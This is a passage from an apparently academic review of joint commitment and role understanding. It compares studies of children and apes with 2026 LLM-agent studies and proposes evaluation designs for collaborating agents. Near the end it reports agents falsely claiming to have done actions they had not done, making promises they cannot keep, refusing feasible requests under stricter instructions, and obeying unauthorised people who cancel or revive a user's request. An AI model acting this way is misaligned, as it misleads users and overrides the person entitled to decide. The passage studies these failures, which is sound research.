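An agent that gives no answer resembles a partner who is not needed, since each of the others can still answer the question. Pitre and colleagues found that such an agent gave an answer in the next round in 50.4% of cases overall, from 10.7% on one set of medical questions to 75.0% on one set about finance. They did not record whether a teammate had asked it to. Every agent sees the others' answers between rounds, so an agent may rejoin the debate without anyone addressing it.

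The reason for the missing answer is often unclear too. In 36.9% of cases the response was blank, which may be a technical fault. In 52.7% the agent reasoned about the question but did not commit to an answer, which is somewhat like a partner being unable to continue. The researchers kept each agent's reasoning from every round, so those records could still be searched for attempts to re-engage an agent.

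### The untested cells

The table compares these studies with the design.

| Study | What the teammate does | Does the subject need it? | Does the subject learn why? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Misses a request | Always | No | Correct answers, rounds and follow-up |
| Wu and colleagues, emotional intelligence | Becomes upset and withdraws | Yes, for a key fact | Yes | Success in bringing it back |
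| Wu and colleagues, initiative | Struggles, in some tasks | The team does | It has to notice | Success in meeting the need |
| Heo and colleagues | Disrupts the work | Partly, since others can cover | No | Soups served and content of messages |
| Pitre and colleagues | Gives no answer | No | Sometimes | Whether it answers in the next round |

The evidence is best for a needed partner who is unwilling to continue, but it covers only how often models succeed. For a needed partner who explains that it is unable to continue, the only evidence is about silent colleagues. For an unneeded partner who is unable to continue, the evidence comes from some of the initiative tasks and the unanswered questions in debates, neither of which isolates attempts to re-engage the partner.

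None of these studies covers the unneeded and unwilling cell, in which a partner openly quits although the subject can finish its own part. That cell would separate Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts most clearly, because the analyst's need for the writer could not explain a protest there. The studies also don't vary the partner's reason or the subject's need while keeping the task the same, so the effects of both on LLM agents are unknown.

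## Testing whether each partner understands the other's role

An analyst can call a silent writer back without knowing much about what the writer does. To find out how much the analyst knows, an experimenter can swap their roles and see how well the analyst does the writer's job.

The test is based on the account of roles in Tomasello's (2019) *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, in which people have roles only when they are doing something together. If one person climbs a tree and accidentally knocks down some apples, which another person gathers, neither has a role. If they are working together to get apples, one is the climber and the other the gatherer. On Tomasello's account, such partners represent the activity on two levels, with the joint goal above and both roles below it. A gatherer who sees the activity this way should learn something about climbing, such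 as which branches are worth trying first, while one who only collects what comes down has no reason to notice such things.

A partner who fails in the exchanged role may still have shared the intention. A surgeon and an anaesthetist operate together, for example, although neither could do the other's job. Bratman's condition that their sub-plans mesh requires each to know roughly what the other will do and when, but not how to do it. The test therefore works best with roles that a partner could learn while performing their own.

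Switching roles readily doesn't show that an animal understands its partner's role either. Christophe Boesch has described chimpanzees taking the roles of chaser, blocker and ambusher when they hunt monkeys. According to other fieldworkers, individual chimpanzees seem to switch between these roles from minute to minute. This could be role reversal, but Tomasello suspects that each chimpanzee is trying to catch the monkey for itself, since the captor gets the most meat, and goes where its chances are best. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to test whether an animal learns anything about one role by playing the other.

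### Role reversal in infants

Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005), in *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants and children*, tested infants aged 12 and 18 months, children with autism and children with other developmental delays. They looked for three types of reversal:

- In a self-self reversal, the adult does something to herself, and the child then does it to himself.
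- In an other-other reversal, the adult does something to the child, and the child does it back to her. For example, she tickles his forearm and he tickles hers.
- In an object-mediated reversal, the two have different parts in an activity with an object, and the child takes over the adult's part. For example, a child who has been holding a toy steady while the adult places things on it starts placing things himself.

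Many infants of both ages made self-self and other-other reversals, but the 12-month-olds had more difficulty than the 18-month-olds with the object-mediated ones. The children with autism showed little evidence of role reversal of any type. Among the 18-month-olds and the children with autism, those who reversed roles more also tended to do better on measures of language. One possible reason is that conversation requires similar reversals. For example, a child whom adults call "you" has to learn to call them "you" and herself "I".

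Carpenter and her co-authors call the behaviour role reversal imitation, but imitation alone doesn't show that a child understands the other's role. A child who pats his head after an adult has patted hers may just be copying a movement. Other-other reversals are harder to explain this way. If an adult tickles a child's arm, the most literal copy would be for the child to tickle his own arm. A child who tickles the adult's arm has at least kept track of who did what to whom, although he may also have learned a routine of tickling back. The result for autism is ambiguous too, since a child who rarely imitates anybody will rarely reverse roles, whatever he understands.

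Tomasello reports that chimpanzees in another study did not reverse roles, either in actions on the body or in actions with objects. In the elevator and double-tube tasks of the 2006 experiment by Warneken and colleagues, children changed roles between sessions, but adults had demonstrated both roles, so the children didn't need to learn the new role by playing the old one.

### Learning one role by playing the other

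In *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) tested whether playing one role helps with the other. They gave two tasks with complementary roles to children aged three and five and to chimpanzees, who worked with partners of their own kind. Subjects played role B either with no experience of the task (the baseline condition) or after playing role A with a different partner (the experimental condition). If playing A teaches something about B, subjects in the experimental condition should do better at B.

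Both species coordinated the two roles and solved the tasks. This was the first experimental demonstration that chimpanzees can coordinate complementary roles. In the second task, neither species was good at waiting for the partner to get into position, although the children hesitated significantly longer when the partner was absent. The main difference was that, after the roles were exchanged, children who had played A were better at B than beginners, whereas chimpanzees did no better for having played A. Fletcher and her co-authors conclude that children combine both roles in a single bird's-eye view of the task and that chimpanzees do not. Tomasello mentions a somewhat similar benefit in adults.

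Because the partner changed, the children could not have improved by getting used to one playmate. But a child who has played A has also seen the apparatus work and knows what reward to expect, and she may be less shy. Any of this could help her with B even if she paid no attention to her partner's role. The chimpanzees had comparable experience and did not benefit, so familiarity with the task does not automatically help, though children may make better use of it than chimpanzees do. The children could also have improved by copying what they had seen their first partner do.

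A test can separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of a partner's role by removing the partner. Warren, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, trained ten chimpanzees on a sequence of two actions. A human partner performed the first action for some chimpanzees, and a non-social object did so for others. The chimpanzee always performed the second. When the sequence then broke down, the chimpanzee could perform both actions but got no help, and the researchers measured whether it could reproduce the first.

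Chimpanzees trained with the object learned the same sequence as those trained with the human, so general knowledge of the task should give neither group much of an advantage. If those trained with the human did better, they had probably represented the first action as a partner's part. With ten animals in two groups, though, only a very large difference would be convincing. The design also doesn't rule out imitation, since an ape may copy a person more readily than an object. To rule it out, an experimenter could hide the partner's movements and let the subject see only their effects. A subject that then performed the partner's part would have had to work out what it involved.

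### Handing over the right tool

A subject can also show what it knows about its partner's role without taking over that role. In *Chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) strategic helping in a collaborative task*, Melis and Tomasello (2013) gave pairs of chimpanzees a food-retrieval task in which each role required a different tool. One chimpanzee had both tools and had to give one to its partner before the pair could get the food. Most of the chimpanzees with both tools gave their partner the one it needed for its role.

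This is hard to reconcile with the finding that chimpanzees learn nothing about role B by playing role A. Perhaps they know what a partner needs without knowing how to do its part. Or they may understand more than they usually bother to show. In his 2022 review, Tomasello reports that chimpanzees recruited the more effective of two partners, so they evidently notice how well a partner performs. But when they could get equally good food alone or with a partner, they chose each option equally often, whereas children preferred to work together.

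The tool result may not be very robust. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (2021) tested only six chimpanzee helpers in its cooperative task, and none of them shared a tool, although they would have gained food by doing so. The bonobo helpers shared consistently once they understood the task and had benefited from sharing, but they didn't seem to match the tool to the partner's need. They handed over tools at random until the partner had the correct one. A pair can therefore succeed even if the helper knows nothing about the partner's role, so the first tool the helper offers is better evidence of understanding than the pair's eventual success.

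This test is easy to adapt to agents. The evaluator can give the analyst four access keys with neutral names, only one of which opens the archive the writer needs. The analyst should be limited to sending one key per turn, because otherwise it could send all four at once. The earlier work must also indicate which key fits. An analyst that guesses will send the right key first in about 10 of 40 episodes, and has less than a 3% chance of doing so in 16 or more.

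### Why swapping two copies proves little

Suppose the evaluator swaps the agents' roles after they have covered two districts in the report on the town's water supply, and the former analyst writes a good paragraph about the third. If both agents are instances of one model, the analyst could have written that paragraph before it worked with the writer. The same is true if the agents are different models but each one's instructions describe both roles.

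Two copies of a model may also be able to predict each other by working out what they would do themselves. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of a model as a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks together. In one condition, the copies automatically shared what they knew about the objects in the house whenever they were in the same room. Even though they shared nothing about their plans or current actions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy at predicting what kind of action its partner would perform rose from 38.0% to 49.4% for the robot and from 36.4% to 51.7% for the human. The researchers suggest that a plausible explanation is self-projection, which would work better when both copies know the same facts, but they did not test this directly.

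People also project themselves onto their partners, but two people are less alike than two copies of a model. Using different models for the two roles should make this shortcut less effective, although models trained on similar text may still make similar choices.

A plain swap can also hide what a partner has learned. If a newcomer to the writer's role already does it perfectly, a former partner cannot do better.

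### A role that must be learned on the job

An exchange is informative only if the role is new to the model, private to the agent that holds it, and learned during the task. In the water report example, the evaluator can add an archive that supplies a reading only when given the right code. For each episode, a program generates the rule for forming the codes. One rule might combine a measuring station's letter with the season, in an order that depends on whether the station is upstream or downstream of the treatment works.

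The program draws the rule at random, so the model cannot have learned it in training. Only the writer has the archive tool, and only the writer's instructions mention it. Those instructions do not contain the rule, so the writer has to work it out by trying codes and reading the error messages.

The analyst could not learn the rule without some evidence about it, however closely it followed the writer's work. So the analyst receives each reading with the code that retrieved it, and the writer's messages mention codes that failed. The analyst does not need this information for its tables.

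1. In a pilot, check that newcomers take clearly longer in the archive role than agents that have been told the rule.
2. Let the analyst and the writer complete three districts.
3. Give the archive role to three agents in separate runs. The former partner is the analyst with its context intact. The reader is a new instance that has only the team's shared record, which includes the messages, the readings with their codes and the finished text. The newcomer is a new instance that has neither.
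4. Give all three the same instructions, rule and fourth district. A new programmed partner takes the analyst's role in every run, so familiarity with the old partner can't help.
5. Count the turns each agent takes to retrieve all the readings for the district, up to a fixed limit.

All three agents run on the same weights, so anything the former partner has learned is in its context. If the reader received that whole context word for word, the two would perform equally well apart from chance. They can differ only because the evaluator withholds from the reader the analyst's private steps, its tool results, and any notes or reasoning that its software has kept. The evaluator therefore has to say exactly what the shared record contains, because otherwise nobody can tell what the comparison measures.

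### Calculating the savings

Psychologists have used savings to measure learning since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus recorded how much faster he could relearn lists of syllables than learn them the first time. Here, savings are the share of the newcomer's turns that an agent with some earlier exposure avoids:

savings = (turns for newcomer − turns for agent) / turns for newcomer × 100%.

The average numbers of turns in the table are invented.

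| Agent in the archive role | What it has from the first three districts | Turns to success | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner | Its own work as analyst, including the shared record | 12 | (20 − 12) / 20 = 40% |
| Reader | The shared record | 15 | (20 − 15) / 20 = 25% |
| Newcomer | Nothing | 20 | Baseline |

The reader's 25% saving shows how much the record alone helps. The former partner saves another 15 percentage points, or 3 turns, so it seems to have gained something from doing the analyst's part that helps with the writer's part and that a reader does not get from the record. For example, it may have noticed and noted down a pattern in the codes while sorting the readings.

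The share of the possible savings that the former partner achieved depends on the pilot. If agents that know the rule still need 8 turns, the maximum saving is 60%, and the former partner has achieved two thirds of that.

But the former partner's advantage may also come from practice with the software. A fourth agent, modelled on the control used by Warren and colleagues, can help separate the two explanations. It works as an analyst for three districts with no writer, while an automatic feed supplies the same readings, codes and failed attempts. If it then took 14 turns in the archive role, a saving of 30%, only 10 of the former partner's 40 percentage points would depend on having had a partner. If it also took 12 turns, it would have learned just as much from the feed, and the evaluator would have no evidence that the analyst regarded the codes as part of anybody's role.

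Even a large advantage over all the other agents would not establish a joint goal, because someone who hopes to take over a colleague's job also has good reason to study how the colleague does it. To find out whether the joint goal matters, the evaluator can repeat the test with an analyst that is assigned the figures as a separate job and exchanges the same messages with the writer. If this analyst saves as much as the original one, it learned about the writer's role without needing a joint goal.

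Detecting a difference between 12 and 15 turns also requires enough episodes. If the number of turns has a standard deviation of 6 in each group, then with 50 independent episodes per group the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/50) = 1.2 turns, and the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 5.4 turns. Dividing by the newcomer's average of 20 turns, and ignoring the uncertainty in that average, gives a difference in savings of about 3 to 27 percentage points. With 20 episodes per group, the interval would include zero.

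### What agents represent about their partners

Four studies from 2026 provide evidence about how well LLM agents understand their partners. None is a role-reversal test, because the agents never take over a partner's role.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had agents perform four tasks from research on human teamwork. In the Map Task, a guide describes a route to a follower, who draws it. In Hidden Profile, three agents pool their facts to choose a candidate. In Shape Factory, agents trade shapes to fill their orders, and in DayTrader they divide money between private and group investments. After every action, the software asked each agent about the state of the task, what its partners were trying to do and what it planned to do. A language model then scored how similar in meaning different agents' answers to the same question were, with 1 for answers that meant the same thing.

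| Task | Partner's intent | Task state | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map Task | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.764 |
| Shape Factory | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.868 |
| Hidden Profile | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.889 |
| DayTrader | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

Agreement was lower on the partner's intent than on the state of the task in all four cases, though in DayTrader the gap was negligible. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents have particular difficulty aligning on partner intent. But the scores measure how similar the partners' answers are, not how accurate they are. In the Map Task, the guide describes a route and the follower draws it. Each says what the other is trying to do, so if both are right, their answers should differ.

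The wording of the questions makes the result still harder to interpret. In the Map Task and Hidden Profile, the question about the task state asked what the agent and its partners were trying to do. The result therefore means that agents gave more similar answers about what they were doing together than about what their partners were doing. Agents that shared a goal and understood their different roles would show the same pattern. Comparing the guide's answer about the follower's intentions with the follower's answer about its own plan would be more informative, and the logs contain both answers.

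Szlatincsán and colleagues compared agents' predictions with what their partners did. Across 1,000 household tasks and four models, they separately varied whether an agent could see what its partner was doing, whether the two shared their knowledge of objects, and whether each had to predict the partner's next action before choosing its own. Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every model, from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Sharing knowledge of objects shortened the work by up to 25%. But having to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that agents sometimes left work undone because they wrongly expected the partner to do it.

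When agents had to make predictions, their instructions also described the partner's available actions, which covered much of the partner's role, but they still predicted poorly. When only the partner's next action counted as correct, and not the one already under way, the best model named the right kind of action in about 35% of cases. The researchers also tested the two Llama models with complete knowledge of the house, and both stayed below 50%. Competence in one's own role is a poor guide to understanding the partner's. DeepSeek V3.2 completed the most tasks, but without shared information its robot was the worst predictor of all.

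In a role-reversal test, an evaluator can also ask the analyst, before the agents swap roles, to predict which code the writer will try next. Because the question may change how the analyst works, the evaluator should copy the analyst's context to a separate instance and question the copy instead.

An agent may also know its partner's role but fail to use that knowledge. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* compares two agents, ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent, in cooking games like Overcooked. ProAgent plans with an LLM. BayesBeliefAgent adds a statistical tracker that infers the partner's current job from its movements. If the movements contradict the tracker's estimate, the LLM has to plan again.

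In the most open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent correctly identified its partner's job in 79% of cases and ProAgent in 78%. Even after identifying it correctly, BayesBeliefAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job of its own in 20% of decisions, compared with 41% for ProAgent. After the partner's movements contradicted an agent's estimate of that job, BayesBeliefAgent switched to a suitable job within three steps 66% of the time, compared with 39% for ProAgent. BayesBeliefAgent's advantage was much smaller in a kitchen where neither cook could manage without the other.

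An analyst might therefore do well as the writer after the two swap roles, even if it made little use of its knowledge of the writer's role while it was the analyst. To find out whether it used that knowledge, the evaluator can have the writer change its method during the third district, for instance by sending readings by season instead of by station, and record whether the analyst rearranges its tables. The tracker in BayesBeliefAgent also uses self-projection, because it judges the partner's movements by what the agent's own controller would do in each job. This works only if the partner does each job much as the agent would.

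Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, provide puzzles that an evaluator could turn into a role-reversal test. Pairs of GPT-4o agents, an older model, held 400 conversations about four puzzles in which the partners had different tools or information:

- In the tangram puzzle, one agent saw a sequence of four abstract symbols and the other had to reproduce it. Pairs succeeded in 34% of conversations.
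- In a version of the Map Task, one agent saw a map with obstacles and the other moved without seeing it. Pairs succeeded in 55%.
- In the grid puzzle, both saw the same target pattern, but one could place only X's and the other only O's. Pairs succeeded in 73%.
- In the scene puzzle, each agent saw a picture with different objects missing, and the pair had to find all the differences. Pairs succeeded in 80%.

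The tangram and map puzzles suit a role exchange best because their two roles are substantially different. An agent that has moved blindly around a map may have learned which directions are useful to someone in that role. In the grid puzzle, an agent that changes from X's to O's has almost nothing new to learn. All four puzzles would still need a hidden rule like the one for the archive, since GPT-4o can take either role from the start.

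The results also show that the measured saving in turns can depend on how failures are counted. Hernandez and Wilson added general advice on collaboration to both agents' instructions, such as to process all feedback and to change strategy after two failures. In the map puzzle, success rose from 55% to 68%, although with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Successful conversations lengthened slightly, from an average of 20.1 turns to 20.7, perhaps because the advice helped the agents solve some of the harder puzzles. The advice therefore appears to increase turns by 3% if the savings formula is applied only to successes, but to reduce them by about 4% if every failure is counted as the full 30 turns allowed. An evaluator should decide in advance how to count failures and report the success rates alongside the savings.

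Across all four puzzles, the advice raised the success rate from 60.5% to 70.5%, although it contained nothing about the partner's particular role. A reader in the archive test might likewise benefit from general hints in the record, such as how the team handled errors, without learning anything about the codes. To check this, the evaluator can give another new instance the record of a different team, whose archive followed a different rule.

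## Testing whether partners treat the joint goal as binding

An analyst that knows the writer's role and calls the writer back whenever the writer stops may still drop the report as soon as it finds something better to do. A partner that treats the joint goal as binding keeps going when it would rather stop, or at least settles the matter with the other partner before leaving. To test for this in children, psychologists compare those who have agreed to do something together with those who do much the same thing without agreeing to. They also set up the task so that the child has to give something up to continue.

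### Agreements and leave-taking

In 2009, Gräfenhain, Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello reported two experiments on the effects of an agreement. In the first, an adult explicitly invited some children to play a game with her and joined others in a game they had already started. In both cases, she then stopped playing without warning. According to the 2025 review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, three-year-olds tried to bring her back more often if she had invited them, but two-year-olds did not.

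In the second experiment, something enticed three- and four-year-olds away from an activity with an adult. Those who had agreed to play with her were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by looking at her or handing her a tool. Vasil and Tomasello (2022) mention that three-year-olds also make excuses for leaving, but only after a joint commitment.

Leave-taking is harder than re-engagement to explain as a preference for the game. A child who walks off to another game evidently prefers that one, so enjoying the first game can't be why she looks back. But she may be following a learned routine, since adults teach children to say goodbye, and an explicit invitation may make the game feel more like an occasion that calls for a goodbye.

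In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), each child either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or assembled her own while the puppet worked on another. After an agreement, children were more likely to wait for the puppet on the way to fetch something, to help it, and to take over its role when necessary. They were not clearly more likely to report the puppet for cheating or to share the rewards equally. Helping and taking over may not show commitment, because a child who wants a shared puzzle finished needs the puppet's part done. Waiting is better evidence, because it delays the child without helping to finish the puzzle.

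Three-year-olds also protest when a partner quits. In *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, 144 children agreed in pairs to play a game, which then broke down for one of three reasons. If the partner deliberately defected, the other child protested and later told on her. If the partner did not know how to play, the other child taught her, and if the apparatus broke, the child blamed the apparatus. Protest was rare among the toddlers in the 2012 study by Warneken and colleagues, but those children were younger and their partner was an unfamiliar adult. Because all the pairs in the newer experiment had made an agreement, the experiment does not show that the agreement caused the protests.

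Some children also release a partner from a joint activity, which on Gilbert's account only someone with a claim on the partner can do. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes an experiment with 60 three-year-olds who had played repeatedly with a partner without any verbal agreement. The partner then left for either a selfish or a moral reason. In both conditions, some children released the partner, and the reason made no detectable difference to the children's reactions. A child who says "you can go" may regard herself as having a claim on her partner, or she may be repeating what adults say.

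### When one partner is paid first

Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children’s Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, had 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half work in pairs on an apparatus. One child in each pair got her reward early and had to keep working for her partner to get one too, although she would gain nothing more herself. Unlike the younger children, the older ones did so eagerly. A further experiment confirmed that the younger children understood how the task worked, so confusion about the apparatus is unlikely to explain the difference.

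The social tool explanation cannot account for why the lucky child carries on, because she no longer needs her partner. The researchers also controlled for general helpfulness, another possible explanation, and found that the older children helped less readily when they and their partners had not been collaborating.

Fairness is harder to rule out as an explanation for helping. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) report that three-year-olds, unlike two-year-olds, also tend to divide rewards more fairly after a collaborative activity. A child who thinks both partners should be rewarded for joint work has a reason to help even if she doesn't feel bound to finish the task.

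Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, put chimpanzees in a similar position with a pulling task. In one condition, one chimpanzee had received its food for free and its partner needed help. In another, the two had already begun to collaborate when one of them needed help. In a control condition, the partner did not need the chimpanzee's help.

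The chimpanzees helped significantly more often in both helping conditions than in the control, often without any begging from the partner, so they did not simply abandon their partners once they had their own reward. They responded to the partner's need, but the researchers found no sign that they helped more during a collaboration than outside one. As with the comparison between toddlers who did and did not need their partner, this does not prove that there is no difference.

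### Apes that return to an activity

Apes also break off and resume their activities without prompting from an experimenter. For *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, Heesen and others spent about 1,300 hours filming 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in four zoos. They recorded 1,180 episodes of grooming and play, with 2,704 interruptions. They counted an interruption when the activity stopped for more than three seconds and at least one ape turned its attention elsewhere. The activity counted as resumed if the pair restarted within two minutes, or later if they had stayed in contact or exchanged signals in the meantime.

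In 1,649 cases, the partners simply paused. Such a pause is hard to tell from the end of an activity, so the researchers concentrated on the 1,052 interruptions with an outside cause. On average, pairs resumed the activity after 71% of these. When they did, they continued the same behaviour 73% of the time, for example by grooming the same part of the body.

The researchers had expected rank and social bond to affect whether apes resumed the joint activity, as both had affected how bonobos communicated before a break. They found neither effect, and suggest that a relationship affects how apes handle an interruption but not whether they return to the activity.

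An ape's return to the same partner is weak evidence of loyalty if that partner has not moved. When partners resumed after another group member interrupted them, one or both had moved more than a short distance in only 16% of cases. Likewise, an ape may return to the same shoulder because it has groomed only half of it.

How often the apes resumed varied with the cause of the interruption. They resumed 86% of the time after noises or movements in the surroundings, but only 28% of the time after the sight or distribution of food. Food is the nearest thing in these data to a better offer, and it usually ended the activity. The two-minute limit exaggerates the effect, because a meal may take longer and stopping to eat is not the same as abandoning the activity. Heesen and her co-authors think that apes may have some sense of joint commitment, but acknowledge that their observations can't show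 what mechanism makes the apes resume.

### How much must a committed partner understand?

Demanding accounts of commitment, such as Gilbert's, require partners to openly express their readiness to each other and to have mutual knowledge that they did. *The Sense of Commitment* questions whether very young children can understand such relations, and proposes a minimal approach on which they may respond to commitments in some sense without that understanding. In one of its examples, a task like the tube with handles, each partner relies on the other's pull, and two adults would naturally sense an implicit commitment.

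*Contractualist Moral Cognition* gives agreement a larger role. It treats the experiments with children as evidence of "we-reasoning", in which people ask what "we" are committed to do, and notes that this is often what they have agreed or would agree to do. The 2009 experiments fit this view because children behaved differently after an explicit invitation. But an invitation may also show a child that the adult is counting on her, which is enough for a minimal account to explain the result. The apes in the zoos made no explicit agreement, so their behaviour supports a minimal account at most.

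An evaluator testing agents can vary agreement and reliance separately. In half of the episodes, the analyst and the writer explicitly agree to produce the water report together. In an independently chosen half, the writer mentions that it has turned down another source of tables. If only the agreement makes the analyst stay longer, reliance alone is not enough to keep it on the task. If the writer's reliance has the same effect without an agreement, a minimal account is enough to explain the behaviour. Neither result would show that the analyst represents mutual knowledge, since a model may just have learned that people who write "agreed" usually follow through.

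### Four tests for agents

The tests require participants to give something up for the joint goal. A child who waits for a partner loses time she could spend on another game. An agent does not get tired, and someone else pays for the extra computing. The evaluator can instead give the agent a limited number of turns, which it also needs for scored work of its own, or make it forgo points. Losing points is a sacrifice only if the model acts to get them. To check this, the evaluator can offer new instances of the model a choice between two solitary tasks that differ only in points. If they pick the task with more points only about half the time, forgoing points is not a sacrifice for that model.

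| Test | What happens | Cost to the analyst | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner finishes first | The analyst has its full score, but the writer needs two turns of help | Two turns that it could spend on a solitary scored task | Whether it continues, for how long, and whether it notifies the writer before stopping |
| A better-paid task appears | A notice offers a solitary task worth three times as many points | The points, if it stays | Whether it stays, asks for release, notifies the writer, hands over its work or leaves silently |
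| A partner has to leave | The software announces that the analyst's session will end in three turns | Turns that it needs for its own last table | Whether it notifies the writer and what it hands over |
| Someone tries to release the agent | An agent outside the partnership says the tables are no longer necessary | Turns spent on checking and on keeping the promise | Whether it continues, asks the writer or drops the work |

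Each test needs a comparison version in which the agents have separate jobs and exchange the same information but make no agreement. As in the interruption test, the instructions should not mention cooperation. The better-paid task should appear on a notice board rather than in a message from the user, because an analyst that leaves after such a message may only be obeying the user.

The evaluator should record separately whether the analyst notifies the writer, hands over its work, and asks to be released, because only Gilbert's account requires the writer's consent before the analyst leaves. To test whether the request for release is more than a courtesy, the evaluator can have the writer consent in half of the episodes and refuse in the other half. If the analyst leaves equally often after either answer, the request was only a courtesy.

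A handover message can also be polite but give the writer nothing to work from, such as "Good luck with the rest!" To check for this, the evaluator can give a new instance whatever the analyst left behind and see whether it can finish the tables. The test can also be reversed, so that the writer has to leave and the evaluator records whether the analyst protests, releases the writer or ignores the announcement.

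### Comparing a partner with a stranger

Consider an example with invented figures. An evaluator runs the first test 200 times, and the analyst helps the writer in 90% of episodes. The evaluator then runs another 200 episodes in which a stranger needs the help instead. The stranger is working on another report and has never exchanged a message with the analyst, but it needs the same help, which takes the analyst the same effort. The analyst helps the stranger in 86% of episodes.

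The difference is 4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 0.032,

or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10. If the true difference is 4 points, the evaluator would need about 1,030 episodes with each kind of agent for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even if the 4-point difference is real, it is not good evidence of commitment, because the analyst would have given nearly all of its help to anyone in the same difficulty. The chimpanzees likewise helped a partner in need whether or not they had been working together. An evaluator who ran only the episodes with the writer would have seen the analyst help 90% of the time and might have taken this for commitment.

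The result does not prove that the analyst lacks a commitment. An agent that helps strangers 86% of the time can favour its partner by at most 14 points, so the test might miss a real commitment. The evaluator can allow for a larger difference by making help more burdensome until strangers receive it about half the time or less. Suppose the analyst then helps the writer in 70% of episodes and the stranger in 40%, with 200 episodes each. General helpfulness cannot explain this 30-point difference, which has a 95% interval from about 21 to 39.

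Familiarity could still explain why the analyst helps the writer more often than the stranger. The analyst has exchanged many messages with the writer and none with the stranger, and a model may treat an agent already present in its context differently from a new one. A third group of episodes can test this with an acquaintance, an agent that has exchanged just as many messages with the analyst as the writer has, but about separate jobs. If the analyst helps the acquaintance about as often as the writer, the agreement has added little. If it helps the acquaintance about as often as the stranger, the agreement probably explains most of the difference.

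### Promises that an agent cannot keep

An agent may fail to do what it promised without acting in bad faith, because it may never have been able to do it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may have no tool for the action, it may not be running at the promised time, or the action may depend on someone it cannot instruct. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty commitment when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow".

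The researchers tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five set-ups, using 293 requests for things like reminders and calls from human staff. One set-up had no tools and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass requests to human staff. A program based partly on another language model labelled the replies.

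Without tools or any information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not done in 8.7%. With a scheduler, they failed in 14.8% of replies. Some of those failures were promises the model could have kept by calling the scheduler. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies without tools, but it also judged the replies, including its own.

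The 45.9% rate probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. The labelling program tended to label responses as failures when human annotators did not, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate in their test could be as low as 31.5%. They also wrote about half of the requests themselves. Models failed on 51.7% of those, but on only 26.2% of the requests taken from commands to voice assistants.

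When the models had no tools, telling them when they could run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions about using the scheduler reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points but increased refusals of requests the agent could have fulfilled by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones reduced failures by 12.5 points and increased these refusals by only 0.8 points. The rewriting made the replies more honest but didn't make the models use the scheduler.

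In the water report example, the analyst might promise to check the writer's draft that evening, even though its software runs it only when a message arrives. If the writer sends nothing, the check won't happen, and a careless evaluator will record a broken promise. The evaluator should list what each agent can do after its turn ends, and count a promise as broken only if the agent could have kept it.

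### Who may release an agent from its promise

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested what an agent does when told to forget a promise it has made. An assistant in a company chat has told one employee, Alice, that it will do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The request is then cancelled by Alice, by a colleague she has named to decide for her, or by another colleague, her manager or a bot. In some versions, a colleague only reports that Alice has cancelled, or Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. An announcement that the condition holds later appears in the chat.

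The researchers assume that only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, can release the assistant, and that rank alone does not give someone this authority. They treat a report that Alice has cancelled as a reason to ask her. They ran 1,440 episodes with each of six models and scored 1,080 of them. Half of the episodes included a written policy about who may cancel. The table shows four kinds of response in the episodes without that policy.

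| Model | Drops the promise although nobody cancelled | Drops it, without asking Alice, when a colleague or bot without authority cancels or hints | Acts after Alice herself cancelled | Acts when a colleague revives what Alice cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 67% |
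| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

Smaller open models often did what Alice had told them not to do. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged her cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later, which suggests it had lost track of it. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made this mistake, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, after a colleague cancelled directly, and in 97% and 100% after the manager did.

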